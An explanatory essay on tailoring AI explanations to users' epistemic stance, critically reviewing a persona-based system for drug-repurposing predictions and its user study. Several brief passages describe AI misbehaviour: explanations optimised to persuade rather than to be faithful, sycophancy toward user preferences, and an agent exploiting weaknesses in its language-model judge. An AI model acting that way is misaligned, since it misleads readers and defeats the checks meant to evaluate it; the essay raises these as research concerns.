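# Should explanations of AI systems adapt to how users weigh evidence, or to who the users are?

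## What it means to fit an explanation to an epistemic stance

Explainable AI tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Designers who tailor these explanations often rely on facts such as the reader's job, education or expertise. Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita (2026), in *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs*, proposed using the reader's epistemic stance instead, which is roughly how the reader weighs evidence.

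Suppose an AI system that looks for new uses for old drugs predicts that fenofibrate, which doctors prescribe to lower blood fats, will also treat coronary artery disease. Two pharmacologists read the prediction. They have the same training and years of practice, and know about the same amount of machine learning. The first wants to know how the drug would make an artery healthier, including which protein it binds, what that protein regulates, and where in the disease this matters. She won't take the prediction seriously until someone shows her these steps. The second has seen many convincing mechanisms fail in trials. He asks how many of the system's earlier predictions held up, and how often it is wrong when it is this confident. A designer who sorts users by expertise will give both of them the same explanation, and at least one of them will probably find it irrelevant.

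### What an AI explanation is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) set out four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Individual users should be able to understand those reasons. The reasons should accurately reflect how the system produced the output. The system should run only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough.

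The reasons can take different forms. A feature-importance explanation scores each input by how far it pushed the output up or down. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, give the example of a recommended change in medication that comes with the scores age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as "with normal kidney function, the system would have left the dose alone." A chain of facts connects the two ends of a prediction. For example, fenofibrate binds a protein, the protein regulates genes for handling fats, and fats build up in diseased coronary arteries.

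None of these gives the second pharmacologist what he asked for. An error rate measures how often the system is wrong over many cases, but it doesn't explain why the system made this prediction.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the AI system actually did. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, since a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that led to the output. Nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, with and without the model's explanation, and tries to predict its answer to a slightly altered question. A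 faithful explanation should improve the observer's predictions.

Fitting explanations to readers can make them less faithful. Showing one pharmacologist the steps and the other the error rate is harmless if both are accurate. But a system that learns to produce whatever each reader finds convincing is learning to be plausible rather than faithful, and a reader who values mechanisms highly is probably the easiest to fool with an invented one.

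### Stance, and the things near it

An epistemic stance is a person's characteristic way of weighing mechanistic detail, uncertainty and kinds of evidence when deciding what to accept. Nunes and colleagues contrast it with static user attributes, which are facts that a system treats as fixed during use, such as age, job, education or expertise level. The system in *Mind the Prompt* (2026), for example, adapts to attributes by rewriting explanations of task plans for three profiles: AI expert, domain expert and non-expert. The differences are not always easy to see. In a construction case, participants correctly identified the intended profile for about 55% of the explanations written for domain experts and 37% of those written for non-experts, compared with about a third expected from guessing.

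Stance is easy to confuse with knowledge, goals and personality. The two pharmacologists would score alike on an exam and still disagree about what they need to see before they believe the prediction. Goals are also separable from stance, at least in principle. The first pharmacologist might pick a compound for a lab test on Monday and write a grant application on Tuesday, but if she has a stance, she will ask for the steps on both days. Personality is broader than stance. For example, researchers often measure need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. A designer might use it to judge how much reading someone will tolerate, but not whether that person would rather think about biological pathways or error rates.

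Momentary uncertainty is what a user does not understand at one point in a task, and it can change with the next question. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring*, studied it with causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. They gave 24 people the graphs and two written versions of the same facts, one plain and one told as a story with characters, and let them move freely among the three. Participants started with the graph and the numbers. They turned to the text when the direction of an effect was unclear, a mechanism was unfamiliar or several paths competed, and then checked their conclusions against another source.

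Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 240 people each saw only one of the two texts. The story's overall effect on accuracy was uncertain, but it helped most clearly on questions about which variables to hold constant when estimating the total effect of one thing on another. So what helped depended a good deal on the question. The researchers were looking for what triggers a switch, not for lasting differences between people, so their results don't rule out a role for stances too.

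People also have explanation preferences, meaning the explanations they say they like or choose, whether or not those explanations help them. Education research offers a warning about preferences. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) reviewed the evidence for the popular idea that students learn best when teaching suits their style, such as visual or verbal. They accepted that these preferences exist, since people readily report them and their scores on one day predict their scores on another.

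Massa and Mayer (2006) ran three experiments using a computer lesson on electronics with help screens in either text or pictures. People's stated preferences predicted which kind of help they chose, but those who got the kind they preferred performed no better. This held across nearly 20 ways of telling visual from verbal learners. Likewise, a pharmacologist who says "show me the mechanism" tells a designer what she prefers, but not whether seeing the mechanism would help her judge the prediction better.

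### Two older ideas behind the term

Educational psychologists call this kind of thinking epistemic cognition. Rinehart, Chinn and Buckland (2014) define it as thinking that bears on reaching epistemic ends, including knowledge, understanding, useful models and explanations. Their AIR model divides it into aims, ideals and reliable processes. Chinn, Barzilai and colleagues illustrate these parts with climate change in *Understanding and Promoting Epistemic Growth*. Someone's aim might be to find out whether the climate is changing, because the answer matters for civic action. Ideals are the standards for judging whether they have succeeded, such as fit with the evidence, with expert judgment or with what friends say. Reliable processes are methods likely to achieve the aim, such as seeking out several viewpoints or checking whether experts agree. The two pharmacologists share an aim, since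 both want to know whether the drug will work, but they differ in their ideals and in the processes they trust.

However, researchers in this tradition would be wary of the word "characteristic". In the extended version of the model that Barzilai and Chinn developed, thinking well includes changing standards and methods when circumstances call for it. The same collection, from Chinn and colleagues, includes a study in which Varda and Kyza had 13 young adults think aloud while they dealt with a simulated social media post. Varda and Kyza warn that people's aims may shift partway through, and that people do not always put them into words. If standards shift as easily as aims, a system that assessed a user's stance only at the start of a session could be relying on an outdated assessment before the session ended.

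Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, draw on the AIR model to describe people who use chatbots. They give each user a three-part profile, $\langle r, p, t \rangle$. The number $r$, from 0 to 1, measures how much error the user will accept to avoid ignorance. A user near 0 would rather miss something true than hear something false, while a user near 1 wants full coverage and will tolerate some mistakes. The second part, $p$, ranks possible responses by how much the user would like them, and $t$ lists the aids the user wants for judging an answer, such as citations. Of the three, $r$ is closest to an epistemic stance, and $p$ formalizes explanation preference. Clark and colleagues warn that serving $p$ too well risks sycophancy, in which a model gives agreeable responses that go along with the user's mistakes.

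In *Précis*, a summary of his 2002 book *The Empirical Stance*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes a stance as a cluster of attitudes that includes intentions, commitments, values and perhaps some factual beliefs. He says empiricists, who tie knowledge to experience, refuse the demand for an explanation at certain crucial points and are dissatisfied with explanations that postulate something beyond experience. The second pharmacologist is a little like this, because a good record is enough for him and he doesn't feel he needs a hidden pathway to explain it.

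In *Ladyman, Lipton, and Teller on The Empirical Stance*, a later reply to critics, van Fraassen takes up the comparison of a stance to a policy. A person can adopt or reject a policy, and it guides decisions without dictating them, so two people with the same policy may decide differently. He adds that taking a stance includes a commitment to keep it. For AI explanations, this means a user's stance is steadier than a passing doubt but more open to change than the user's age. It also means a designer who knew a user's stance perfectly could still misjudge what that user needs in a particular case.

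Some authors use "epistemic stance" to describe what a designer decides an AI system should prioritise. Meske and colleagues list it among the features that separate ordinary explainable AI, which puts fidelity to the algorithm first, from what they call Explanatory AI, which puts plausibility in context first but is still bound by fidelity and truthfulness. In the proposal from Nunes and colleagues, the stance belongs to the reader.

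### Sorting people by what they know and need

The argument against sorting people by expertise or role predates the proposal to use stances. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) found that earlier frameworks either ranked users from novice to expert or grouped them by role, such as a model's builders, its operators and the people who act on its outputs. Either way, the designer infers a person's needs from their category.

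Suresh and colleagues object that sorting people by role mixes up what they know with what they need. The "consumers" of a diagnostic model include doctors and patients, who are likely to need different explanations. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having the developer's training. Roles also suggest that needs are fixed, although they change as people get used to a system. A single scale of expertise leaves out what people learn from practice and from their own lives, and how knowledge carries over from one field to another. Clinicians who ask for a primer on AI, for example, have used other fallible technologies and already understand that a model's output will not be perfect.

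Suresh and colleagues' replacement describes knowledge and needs separately. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long schooling, instrumental knowledge from working with tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience, including the values of a person's culture. Each of these can concern machine learning, the data domain (such as medicine or lending) or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings. If an AI system turns down a loan, an explanation in the machine-learning context would describe parts of the model, while one in the data domain might cover gaps in the training data. An explanation that considered the milieu would include redlining, the past practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, as a reason for those gaps. Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability with this scheme and found instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 and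 personal knowledge of it in 2.

Needs come at three levels. The top level consists of the long-term goals of understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging a model, acting on its output and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five immediate tasks, such as assessing whether one prediction is reliable. The levels don't map one to one, so a doctor deciding on a treatment and a patient who wants to contest the decision may both have to check the same prediction.

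This is a much finer description than "expert" or "novice", but it covers knowledge and needs and leaves out stances. The two pharmacologists could have the same knowledge in every context, and the same objective, and still ask for different things. A defender of the framework could answer that they are doing different tasks, since she is tracing what influenced the output while he is checking its reliability, or that the difference belongs under personal knowledge, which does include values and attitudes. I think this defense only partly succeeds, because knowing their stances, unlike knowing their current tasks, lets us predict that next month, with another drug and another purpose, she will again ask about influences and he will again ask about reliability. If that prediction fails, a designer only needs to know the task.

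### The test any basis for adapting must pass

Researchers could group users by stance, expertise, role or knowledge, and the same test applies to each grouping. Pashler and colleagues developed it for learning styles. Researchers divide people into groups, randomly assign the members of each group to one of at least two methods, and then give everyone the same assessment. The results support tailoring only if the method that works best for one group differs from the method that works best for another, a pattern called a crossover interaction.

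An example with invented numbers illustrates the point. The score is the percentage of an AI system's predictions that a reader correctly accepts or rejects, and groups A and B are the same size.

| | Mechanistic explanation | Brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 70 |
| Group B | 65 | 75 |
| Average if everyone gets it | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Giving everyone the mechanistic explanation produces an average score of 72.5, and so does giving everyone the brief one. Matching gives group A the mechanistic explanation and group B the brief one, for an average of 77.5. Knowing which group each user belongs to therefore raises the average by 5 points.

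| | Mechanistic explanation | Brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 70 |
| Group B | 75 | 70 |
| Average if everyone gets it | 77.5 | 70 |

The mechanistic explanation still helps the groups by different amounts, 10 points for group A and 5 for group B, and a large enough study would find that difference statistically significant. But the mechanistic explanation is best for everyone, so giving it to all users produces an average of 77.5, and no way of sorting them can improve on that. Giving group B the brief version, perhaps because its members said they liked brevity, would lower the average to 75.

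In general, write $s_g(e)$ for the average score of group $g$ with explanation $e$, and $w_g$ for that group's share of users. The gain from matching is

$$\sum_g w_g \max_e s_g(e) \; - \; \max_e \sum_g w_g \, s_g(e).$$

In the first term, each group gets its own best explanation, and in the second, everyone gets the single explanation with the highest overall average. The gain is zero when one explanation is best for every group, and it shrinks when one group is small. With the first table's scores and only one user in ten in group B, matching scores 1 point higher than giving everyone the mechanistic explanation (79.5 against 78.5). Sorting mistakes also reduce the gain. In the first table, each misplaced person loses 10 points, so with equal groups, a questionnaire that misplaced a quarter of each would halve the gain from 5 points to 2.5.

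The test can still support tailoring if group A outscores group B with both explanations, so a basis for tailoring isn't ruled out just because it partly tracks ability. The best explanation for a group also doesn't have to be the one that seems to suit it. If people who love mechanisms judged predictions better with only an error rate, and everyone else judged them better with the mechanism, that would also be a crossover.

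Comparing tailored explanations with untailored ones gives weaker evidence that fit helps than comparing matched explanations, made for the user's own group, with mismatched ones, made for another group. *Mind the Prompt* reports a trend towards better understanding with its adapted explanations than with the initial ones, but the rewritten versions may just be better for everybody. Researchers need to compare matched and mismatched explanations to find out.

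Learning styles did badly on this test. As of 2008, Pashler and colleagues had found only one study of them that might meet their criteria, by Sternberg and colleagues (1999), and they thought it weak. It placed about a third of its 324 students in the relevant groups, and matched students showed an advantage only in heavily processed scores, after outliers had been removed for unspecified reasons. Pashler and colleagues did accept that the best teaching method depends on what a student already knows. Prior knowledge is close to the expertise that Nunes and colleagues want to move away from, so there is already some evidence for the older way of adapting.

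Pashler and colleagues concede one case in which sorting could be worthwhile without a crossover. Suppose group B scores 70 with either explanation, while group A still gains 10 points from the mechanistic one, which takes ten minutes longer to read. Giving everyone the mechanistic explanation would lower no one's score, but sorting would save each member of group B ten minutes.

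## Explanations of drug predictions fitted to two kinds of expert

Nunes and colleagues propose that explanations should fit epistemic stances, and they built a system that tries to do this for drug predictions. They asked 22 people with biomedical training to compare its explanations with those of an earlier system that gives everyone the same explanations. The participants mostly preferred the new ones, but it's harder to tell whether that was because the explanations fitted them or were better for anyone.

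### Paths through a knowledge graph

Both systems use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, or entities. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (fenofibrate, binds, PPARα). PPARα is a protein that helps control how the body handles fats. The main experiments use Hetionet, a graph that combines 29 sources and has more than 45,000 entities, including drugs, genes and diseases.

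Predicting a new use for a drug means predicting a missing link, in this case (fenofibrate, treats, coronary artery disease). A path is a chain of existing links from the drug to the disease, such as the one from fenofibrate through PPARα to coronary artery disease.

Many paths can connect the same drug and disease, and some explain very little. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug. Sunitinib is an anticancer agent, anticancer agents treat cancer, and kidney cancer is a cancer. All of this is true, and a pharmacologist would learn nothing from it. Their system, REx, therefore favours paths through specific entities. It scores an entity $v$ by its information content,

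$$IC(v) = -\log \frac{\deg(v)}{|\mathcal{G}|},$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of facts that mention the entity and $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of facts in the graph. An entity that appears in one fact out of 10,000 scores twice as high as one that appears in one out of 100. The relevance of a path is the average score along it. In AIhub's *Rewarding explainability in drug repurposing with knowledge graphs* (2025), a plain-language account of REx, the example of a specific entity is "VEGF signaling pathway" and the example of a broad one is "cancer".

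REx learns to find paths by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries things and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. The agent starts at the drug and at each step follows a link or stops, without information about which disease it should reach. Its reward is fidelity times relevance, where fidelity is 1 if the path ends at the right disease and 0 if it doesn't. Fidelity here isn't the same as faithfulness, because the path records the agent's steps to the disease but doesn't show why its neural network favoured those links over others.

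REx then sorts the paths by type, keeps the most informative path of each type, merges them into one diagram and adds some broader medical categories for context. The diagrams can get crowded, since REx found an average of 12 relevant paths per hypothesis in Hetionet. Its paths in that graph also rely heavily on side effects. For example, part of its explanation for why vincristine treats blood cancers is that vincristine and a related drug, vinblastine, can both damage hearing. A shared side effect suggests that two drugs may act alike, but it doesn't explain how either treats cancer. REx's explanation for fenofibrate also included side effects, whereas the newer system's explanation kept closer to the mechanism.

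### From 125 comments to Elena and Leo

To find out how experts differ, Nunes and colleagues recruited 11, from PhD students to professors. Four came from the life sciences, five from computer science or AI with some biomedical experience, and two from computational biology. They judged explanations for two tasks, finding new uses for drugs and predicting which proteins a drug acts on. For each task, four systems each gave one explanation for each of ten hypotheses. The systems were REx, a reduced version of REx, and two older path-finders, MINERVA and PoLo. The experts rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on validity (whether it fits established biology), relevance (whether it highlights mechanisms that bear on the prediction) and completeness (whether it has enough causal detail without clutter), and also wrote comments.

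Some of the 11 experts did both tasks, so there were 15 written responses, which contained 125 statements. The researchers rewrote the statements by hand in a standard form, such as "I prefer explanations that...", and joined those from each response into one block of text. A language model, Sentence-BERT, converted each block into a list of 768 numbers, so that blocks with similar meanings got similar numbers. The researchers then used three clustering algorithms to sort the responses into between two and five groups by similarity. All three algorithms gave the best results with two groups. One group contained 13 responses and the other contained 2.

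Finally, OpenAI's o3-pro model turned each group's responses into a persona, a written profile of a type of user. The larger group's persona, Elena, "trusts nothing but rock-solid mechanistic logic". She wants precise relations such as "inhibits", distrusts shared side effects and vague words such as "causes", and accepts extra material only if it bears on the core mechanism. The smaller group's persona, Leo, wants a few concise links around one central connection, with only enough detail to be complete.

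Leo is based on very little evidence. Nunes and colleagues told o3-pro to treat a trait as core if more than 40% of a group expressed it. Leo's group had only two responses, so a trait in either one would reach 50% and qualify. One person could have written both responses, since they came from different tasks. The researchers describe Leo's sources as two users, but they also give Elena's group a size of 13, which can't be a count of people because there were only 11 experts.

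A 13 to 2 split also looks more like a consensus with two outliers than two schools of thought. Nunes and colleagues conclude that stances cut across professions, and Elena's group did include both laboratory researchers and AI modellers. But given the mix of experts in the study, any group with 13 of the 15 responses would have included both.

The two personas also cover only part of what an epistemic stance includes. Both want a mechanism, but they disagree about how much detail it needs and how specific the links should be. Neither would ask how often the system's earlier predictions held up, as the more sceptical pharmacologist did, and nobody could learn that from a path through the graph. The study therefore varies something closer to explanation preference among people who already accept mechanisms as the right kind of evidence.

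### How a persona shapes the explanation

The formal definition adds one ingredient to REx. Let $\alpha(p)$ be the fidelity of a path $p$, $\beta(p)$ its relevance, and $\gamma(p, \theta)$ a score for how well it suits an epistemic stance $\theta$. Some rule combines the three scores into a single total, $T_\theta(p)$. An adaptive explanation for the link between a drug and a disease is a set of paths from one to the other, each with the highest total that any such path can reach:

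$$T_\theta(p_j) = \max_{p} T_\theta(p).$$

So the best path depends on whose stance goes into the formula.

To get the stance score, the researchers gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, the profile of Elena or Leo and had it rate each path for validity ($v$), completeness ($c$) and relevance ($r$). The persona's reward is the plain average of the three, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$R_{\text{persona}} = \frac{v + c + r}{3}.$$

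The agent's reward for a path at training step $t$ is then

$$R(p, t) = \alpha(p) \times \begin{cases} R_{\text{persona}}(p) & \text{if } \beta(p) > \tau(t) \\ 0.25 & \text{if } 0.5 \le \beta(p) \le \tau(t) \\ 0.10 & \text{if } \beta(p) < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

A path that doesn't reach the disease gets no reward. A path that reaches it through generic entities gets 0.10, and a moderately specific one gets 0.25. The persona's ratings count only for paths whose relevance is above the threshold $\tau(t)$, which rises during training. This lets the agent learn to reach diseases before its paths have to suit Elena or Leo, and it avoids rating poor paths. If GPT-4o-mini, using Elena's profile, rates a path 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the reward is the mean, 0.8.

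The formula and the equal weights are the same for both personas, so the difference in training comes from the profile in the prompt. The reward applies to one path at a time, which suits Elena better than Leo. Elena's complaints about vague relations also apply to single paths. But one of the comments used to create Leo asked for several paths and a limit on their number, and a path's reward doesn't depend on how many others the reader will see.

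The argument for using a language model here is that it saves expert time. Nunes and colleagues estimate that training on human feedback would take about 5,000 expert ratings. At three minutes each, that is 250 hours, and biomedical experts are scarce. Training with a persona took 1.34 hours, which is 187 times faster. (A persona rating takes 2.1 seconds, so 5,000 in a row would take 2.9 hours. Presumably the model rated fewer paths or rated several at once.) Creating the personas also takes some expert time. If each of the 15 responses in the first study covered all 40 explanations at three minutes apiece, that study took about 30 hours. But it only has to be done once, whereas each new agent trained on human feedback would need another 250 hours.

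With personas, the system also doesn't have to track individual users. A new user answers a few questions and gets the explanations meant for whichever persona is closer. Because personas can turn into stereotypes, Nunes and colleagues built theirs from comments about explanations instead of demographic facts, and had o3-pro record how many responses supported each trait.

### How well a persona stands in for an expert

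All of this depends on whether the language model rates paths as the right kind of expert would. The researchers tested this by having it rate the 40 explanations per task that the experts had rated, once with each profile, and comparing its ratings with the experts' averages. For new uses of drugs, the ratings made with Elena's profile correlated with those averages at 0.74 to 0.80. For drug–protein predictions, the correlations were 0.56 for validity, 0.62 for completeness and 0.73 for relevance. With Leo's profile, they ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 over both tasks.

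These are good correlations, but they compare each persona with the average of all the experts, not with the experts behind that persona. Leo, who came from 2 responses, mostly matched that average better than Elena, who came from 13, which would be strange if Leo's ratings captured a minority stance. A simpler explanation is that both profiles pick up the general quality of the explanations. The 40 explanations came from systems that differed a lot. For example, the experts' mean validity rating on new uses for drugs was 4.0 for REx and 2.9 for PoLo, so a judge that could only tell REx from PoLo would still agree with them to some extent. The profiles also came from the experts' comments on these same explanations, so the test reused old material.

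Averaging the experts' ratings also makes the personas look better. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. On four of the measures, a single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26, but the reliability of the panel's average was 0.79 to 0.84. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, agreement between two experts was 0.40 on the measure that experts found hardest to judge, while two language models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The study warns against concluding that the models beat the experts, since averaging removes each rater's quirks. But an epistemic stance is supposed to account for some of those quirks. A persona for a stance should therefore match experts who hold it better than it matches other experts, and Nunes and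 colleagues don't report that comparison.

Research gives some support to using language models as judges. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a model's scores for tutoring responses with those of eight people with experience teaching maths. The overall correlation was 0.71, with 0.54 for usefulness and 0.79 for how caring the response was.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It also studied explanations from paths in a knowledge graph, in this case for film recommendations. One path leads from a user who watched *Interstellar* through the drama genre to *Dark Water*. The study had 14 language models rate explanations of this type and compared the results with ratings from 216 people. The models ranked the explanations in a moderately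 similar order to people, but their scores agreed poorly with people's. The agreement varied with the size of the model and with which quality of the explanation it was rating.

Poor agreement on scores can matter even when the ranking is right. In the drug system, a persona's rating is weighed against fixed rewards of 0.25 and 0.10. If the model rates too harshly, a specific path can receive a lower reward than a vaguer one. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend larger models as judges, whereas Nunes and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini to balance cost and reasoning ability.

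Wardatzky and colleagues also found that neither people nor models reliably noticed false content. That is less of a worry for the paths in the drug study, because the agent can only follow links in the graph. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the paragraphs that went with the diagrams, and the graph doesn't prevent it from adding false details to them.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of language models in place of people in behavioural research, which has produced some impressive results. Park and colleagues built simulations from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people, and these predicted a person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Toubia and colleagues got 88% with economics experiments. Those simulations used a large amount of data about each person, whereas Elena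 is a short profile of what 13 responses had in common.

Hullman and colleagues call the usual procedure "validate-then-simulate": researchers check a model against people in one setting and then rely on it in a related one. The persona study follows this procedure. During the check, GPT-4o-mini compared explanations from four systems side by side. During training, it rated the paths that an agent was producing, and the agent learned to produce whatever got high ratings. The agent could therefore learn to exploit a weakness in GPT-4o-mini's judgment that did no harm in the check.

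For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues instead favour statistical calibration, which still involves some people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persona rates 1,000 explanations and averages 4.2. Experts rate a random 50 of these and average 3.8, while the persona averages 4.3 on the same 50. The persona's ratings are therefore 0.5 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 3.7. This would need far fewer than 5,000 expert ratings.

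Nunes and colleagues justify building personas from data partly by citing *The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins and colleagues, 2025) as finding that personas a language model invents from scratch lack authenticity compared with personas grounded in data. The study didn't quite test this, because neither of the two sets of personas it compared came from user data. Ten experts in human–computer interaction made up one persona each, GPT-4o made up another ten, and 54 laypeople rated all 20. They found GPT-4o's personas more informative, more consistent and clearer, but also more stereotypical, and there was no significant difference in believability. All of GPT-4o's characters had office jobs and were between 27 and 50, while the experts' characters included a ten-year-old, a firefighter and several retirees.

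The worry about stereotypes applies to Elena and Leo, since a language model wrote their profiles too. But Lazik and colleagues studied how readers perceive personas, and a persona that readers find believable can still give ratings that no real expert would give.

### What the 22 participants preferred

For the main test, Nunes and colleagues recruited 22 new participants, mostly early-career researchers. About two thirds were life scientists. Each first took a three-question quiz, choosing between detailed steps and a streamlined account, between direct mechanistic links and high-level context, and between specific relations such as "binds" and broader ones such as "causes". The first option in each pair counted towards Elena and the second towards Leo, and the majority decided each participant's assignment. Ten participants were assigned to Elena and 12 to Leo.

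Everyone then saw the same ten drug hypotheses, each with two explanations, one from REx and one from the agent trained with their own persona. They rated both explanations and picked the one they preferred. The table gives the average ratings and a measure of how well the participants agreed with each other.

| | REx (all 22) | Elena's version (10 people) | Leo's version (12 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
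| Validity, 1 to 5 | 3.50 | 3.81 | 4.06 |
| Relevance, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.77 | 4.02 |
| Completeness, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.88 | 3.55 |
| Chose it over REx | – | 76.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement on validity | 0.64 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.64 | 0.51 | −1.40 |
| Agreement on completeness | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The adapted versions have higher averages than REx on all three ratings, though Leo's advantage on completeness is only 0.10. Results varied by drug. For the first hypothesis, REx averaged 2.55 for completeness and Elena's version 4.40, and one participant called the REx explanation too complex because it included so many similar drugs. For the third hypothesis, REx scored highest on completeness, with 4.09 against 3.20 for Elena's version and 3.00 for Leo's, which suggests that trimming an explanation can remove things readers want.

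The agreement figures are intraclass correlations. They compare how much the explanations differ in their average ratings with how much the raters disagree about them:

$$ICC = 1 - \frac{\text{variation from disagreement}}{\text{variation between explanations}}.$$

A value near 1 means the raters agree about which explanations are better. Leo's −1.40 for relevance means variation from disagreement was 2.4 times the variation between explanations, so there was no detectable agreement. Nunes and colleagues suggest that Leo's thin basis left participants to apply their own standards.

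Agreement was also weaker elsewhere than the table makes it look, because these figures describe the average of a whole group, and larger groups have steadier averages. The agreement for a single rater in a group of $k$ people is

$$ICC_1 = \frac{ICC_k}{k - (k-1)\,ICC_k}.$$

For relevance, this gives about 0.07 for REx and 0.09 for Elena's version. Individual experts hardly agreed, which supports the view that experts differ. But if Elena and Leo captured the important differences, people within each group should agree much more than people in the mixed group do, and they don't. The effect could be hidden if Leo's ten explanations were all about equally good, because his group would then have little to agree about. It would be better to check whether each group agrees more than the mixed group about the same REx explanations, and the data for that already exist.

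The preference percentages also need some care. Leo's 63.3% is about 76 choices out of 120. If all 120 were independent coin flips, we'd expect 60, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so 76 would be $z \approx 2.9$ standard deviations above chance. Nunes and colleagues' binomial test assumes this independence and gives $p = .005$. But 12 people made ten choices each, and someone who likes short explanations will probably keep choosing them. If two choices by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 9\rho$. This lowers $z$ to about 2.1 if $\rho = 0.1$, and to about 1.5 if $\rho = 0.3$, which is below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

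Those two correlations are only illustrations, since Nunes and colleagues don't report the actual value. Elena's result is more robust. Her group chose the adapted version in 76 of 100 cases, which gives a $z$ of 5.2 if the choices are independent and 2.7 if $\rho$ is 0.3. Neither calculation accounts for everyone seeing the same ten hypotheses, so a bad REx explanation for one drug could have shifted many choices at once.

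### Whether fit or quality explains the preference

Elena's group compared REx with Elena's version, and Leo's group compared REx with Leo's version, so nobody in the study saw the version meant for the other group. The study therefore couldn't have found the crossover interaction needed to show that sorting people helps. The results could look the same if both new versions were better than REx for everyone.

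Both groups may dislike the same things about the old REx explanations, in which case fixing those things would please both. REx's paths in Hetionet lean on side effects, and its diagrams can be crowded. Elena is profiled as disliking both, but most pharmacologists might too. Participants in Leo's group called the REx explanations too complex and overwhelming, and the complaint about too many similar drugs came up in a comparison with Elena's version.

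Nunes and colleagues can point to the reasons participants gave, which differed as the two stances should. Leo's group praised explanations that were concise but kept the essentials, while Elena's group valued a complete overview and accepted complexity when it served a purpose. However, the two groups read different explanations, and people who read a shorter text are more likely to praise it for being short. The missing comparison would have taken little work to add, since both agents already existed. Each participant would have had to judge 30 explanations instead of 20.

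Another problem is that the explanations differed in wording. GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph to accompany each diagram. Its instructions included the persona's profile for the adapted explanations, so that the text would reflect what Elena or Leo cares about, but not for REx. Participants may have preferred the adapted version because of the paragraph, in which case training the agents was unnecessary and a different prompt would have been enough. Giving the REx diagrams the same persona-based wording would separate the effect of the wording from that of the diagrams.

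It's also unclear whether the quiz sorts people in the same way as the clustering. The clustering put only 2 of the 15 original responses in Leo's group, but the quiz put 12 of 22 participants there. The new participants were younger and may have been different, or the quiz may measure something else. The comments behind Elena include a request for explanations that combine genetic, therapeutic and ontological information, yet choosing high-level ontological context in the quiz earned a point for Leo. With only three questions, one unrepresentative answer can also change someone's group.

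Even if the quiz works, the quiz and the study both measure which explanations people prefer. Massa and Mayer's electronics students also chose the type of help they said they liked, but learned no more from it. Participants in the drug study never had to decide whether a drug was worth testing, so we can't tell from the results whether Elena's version would help a pharmacologist drop a bad candidate sooner.

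Simulated participants couldn't answer the question either. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues that reran 156 experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but, depending on the model, also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test with personas might well find that mismatched explanations do worse even if real experts showed no difference.

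### Two agents, not two accounts of one prediction

The system trains a separate path-finding agent for each persona, rather than making one prediction about fenofibrate and describing it in Elena's way or Leo's. The two agents have different networks and can take different routes through the graph, so pharmacologists with different personas would read about different computations. Each explanation can accurately record its own agent's route, but it doesn't describe the other agent's route or REx's.

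The agents could also disagree about the prediction itself. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita checked whether persona training made predictions worse. The adapted system ranked the right answer first in 35.8% of test cases, compared with 33.8% for REx. This is best treated as a tie, because the standard deviations between training runs were as high as 2.8 percentage points. But they give only one set of figures for adaptive explanations, and don't report how often Elena's agent and Leo's agent reach different answers. If a reader's stance can change which drugs the system recommends, the system is adapting its predictions as well as its explanations.

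How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita wanted scientific explanations, which show that a prediction makes sense given what biologists already know. For that purpose, two different paths can both be good explanations, just as two textbooks can explain the same drug in different ways. Someone deciding whether to trust the system, however, needs to know how it reached this particular prediction. Switching to another agent gives that person a new prediction to check.

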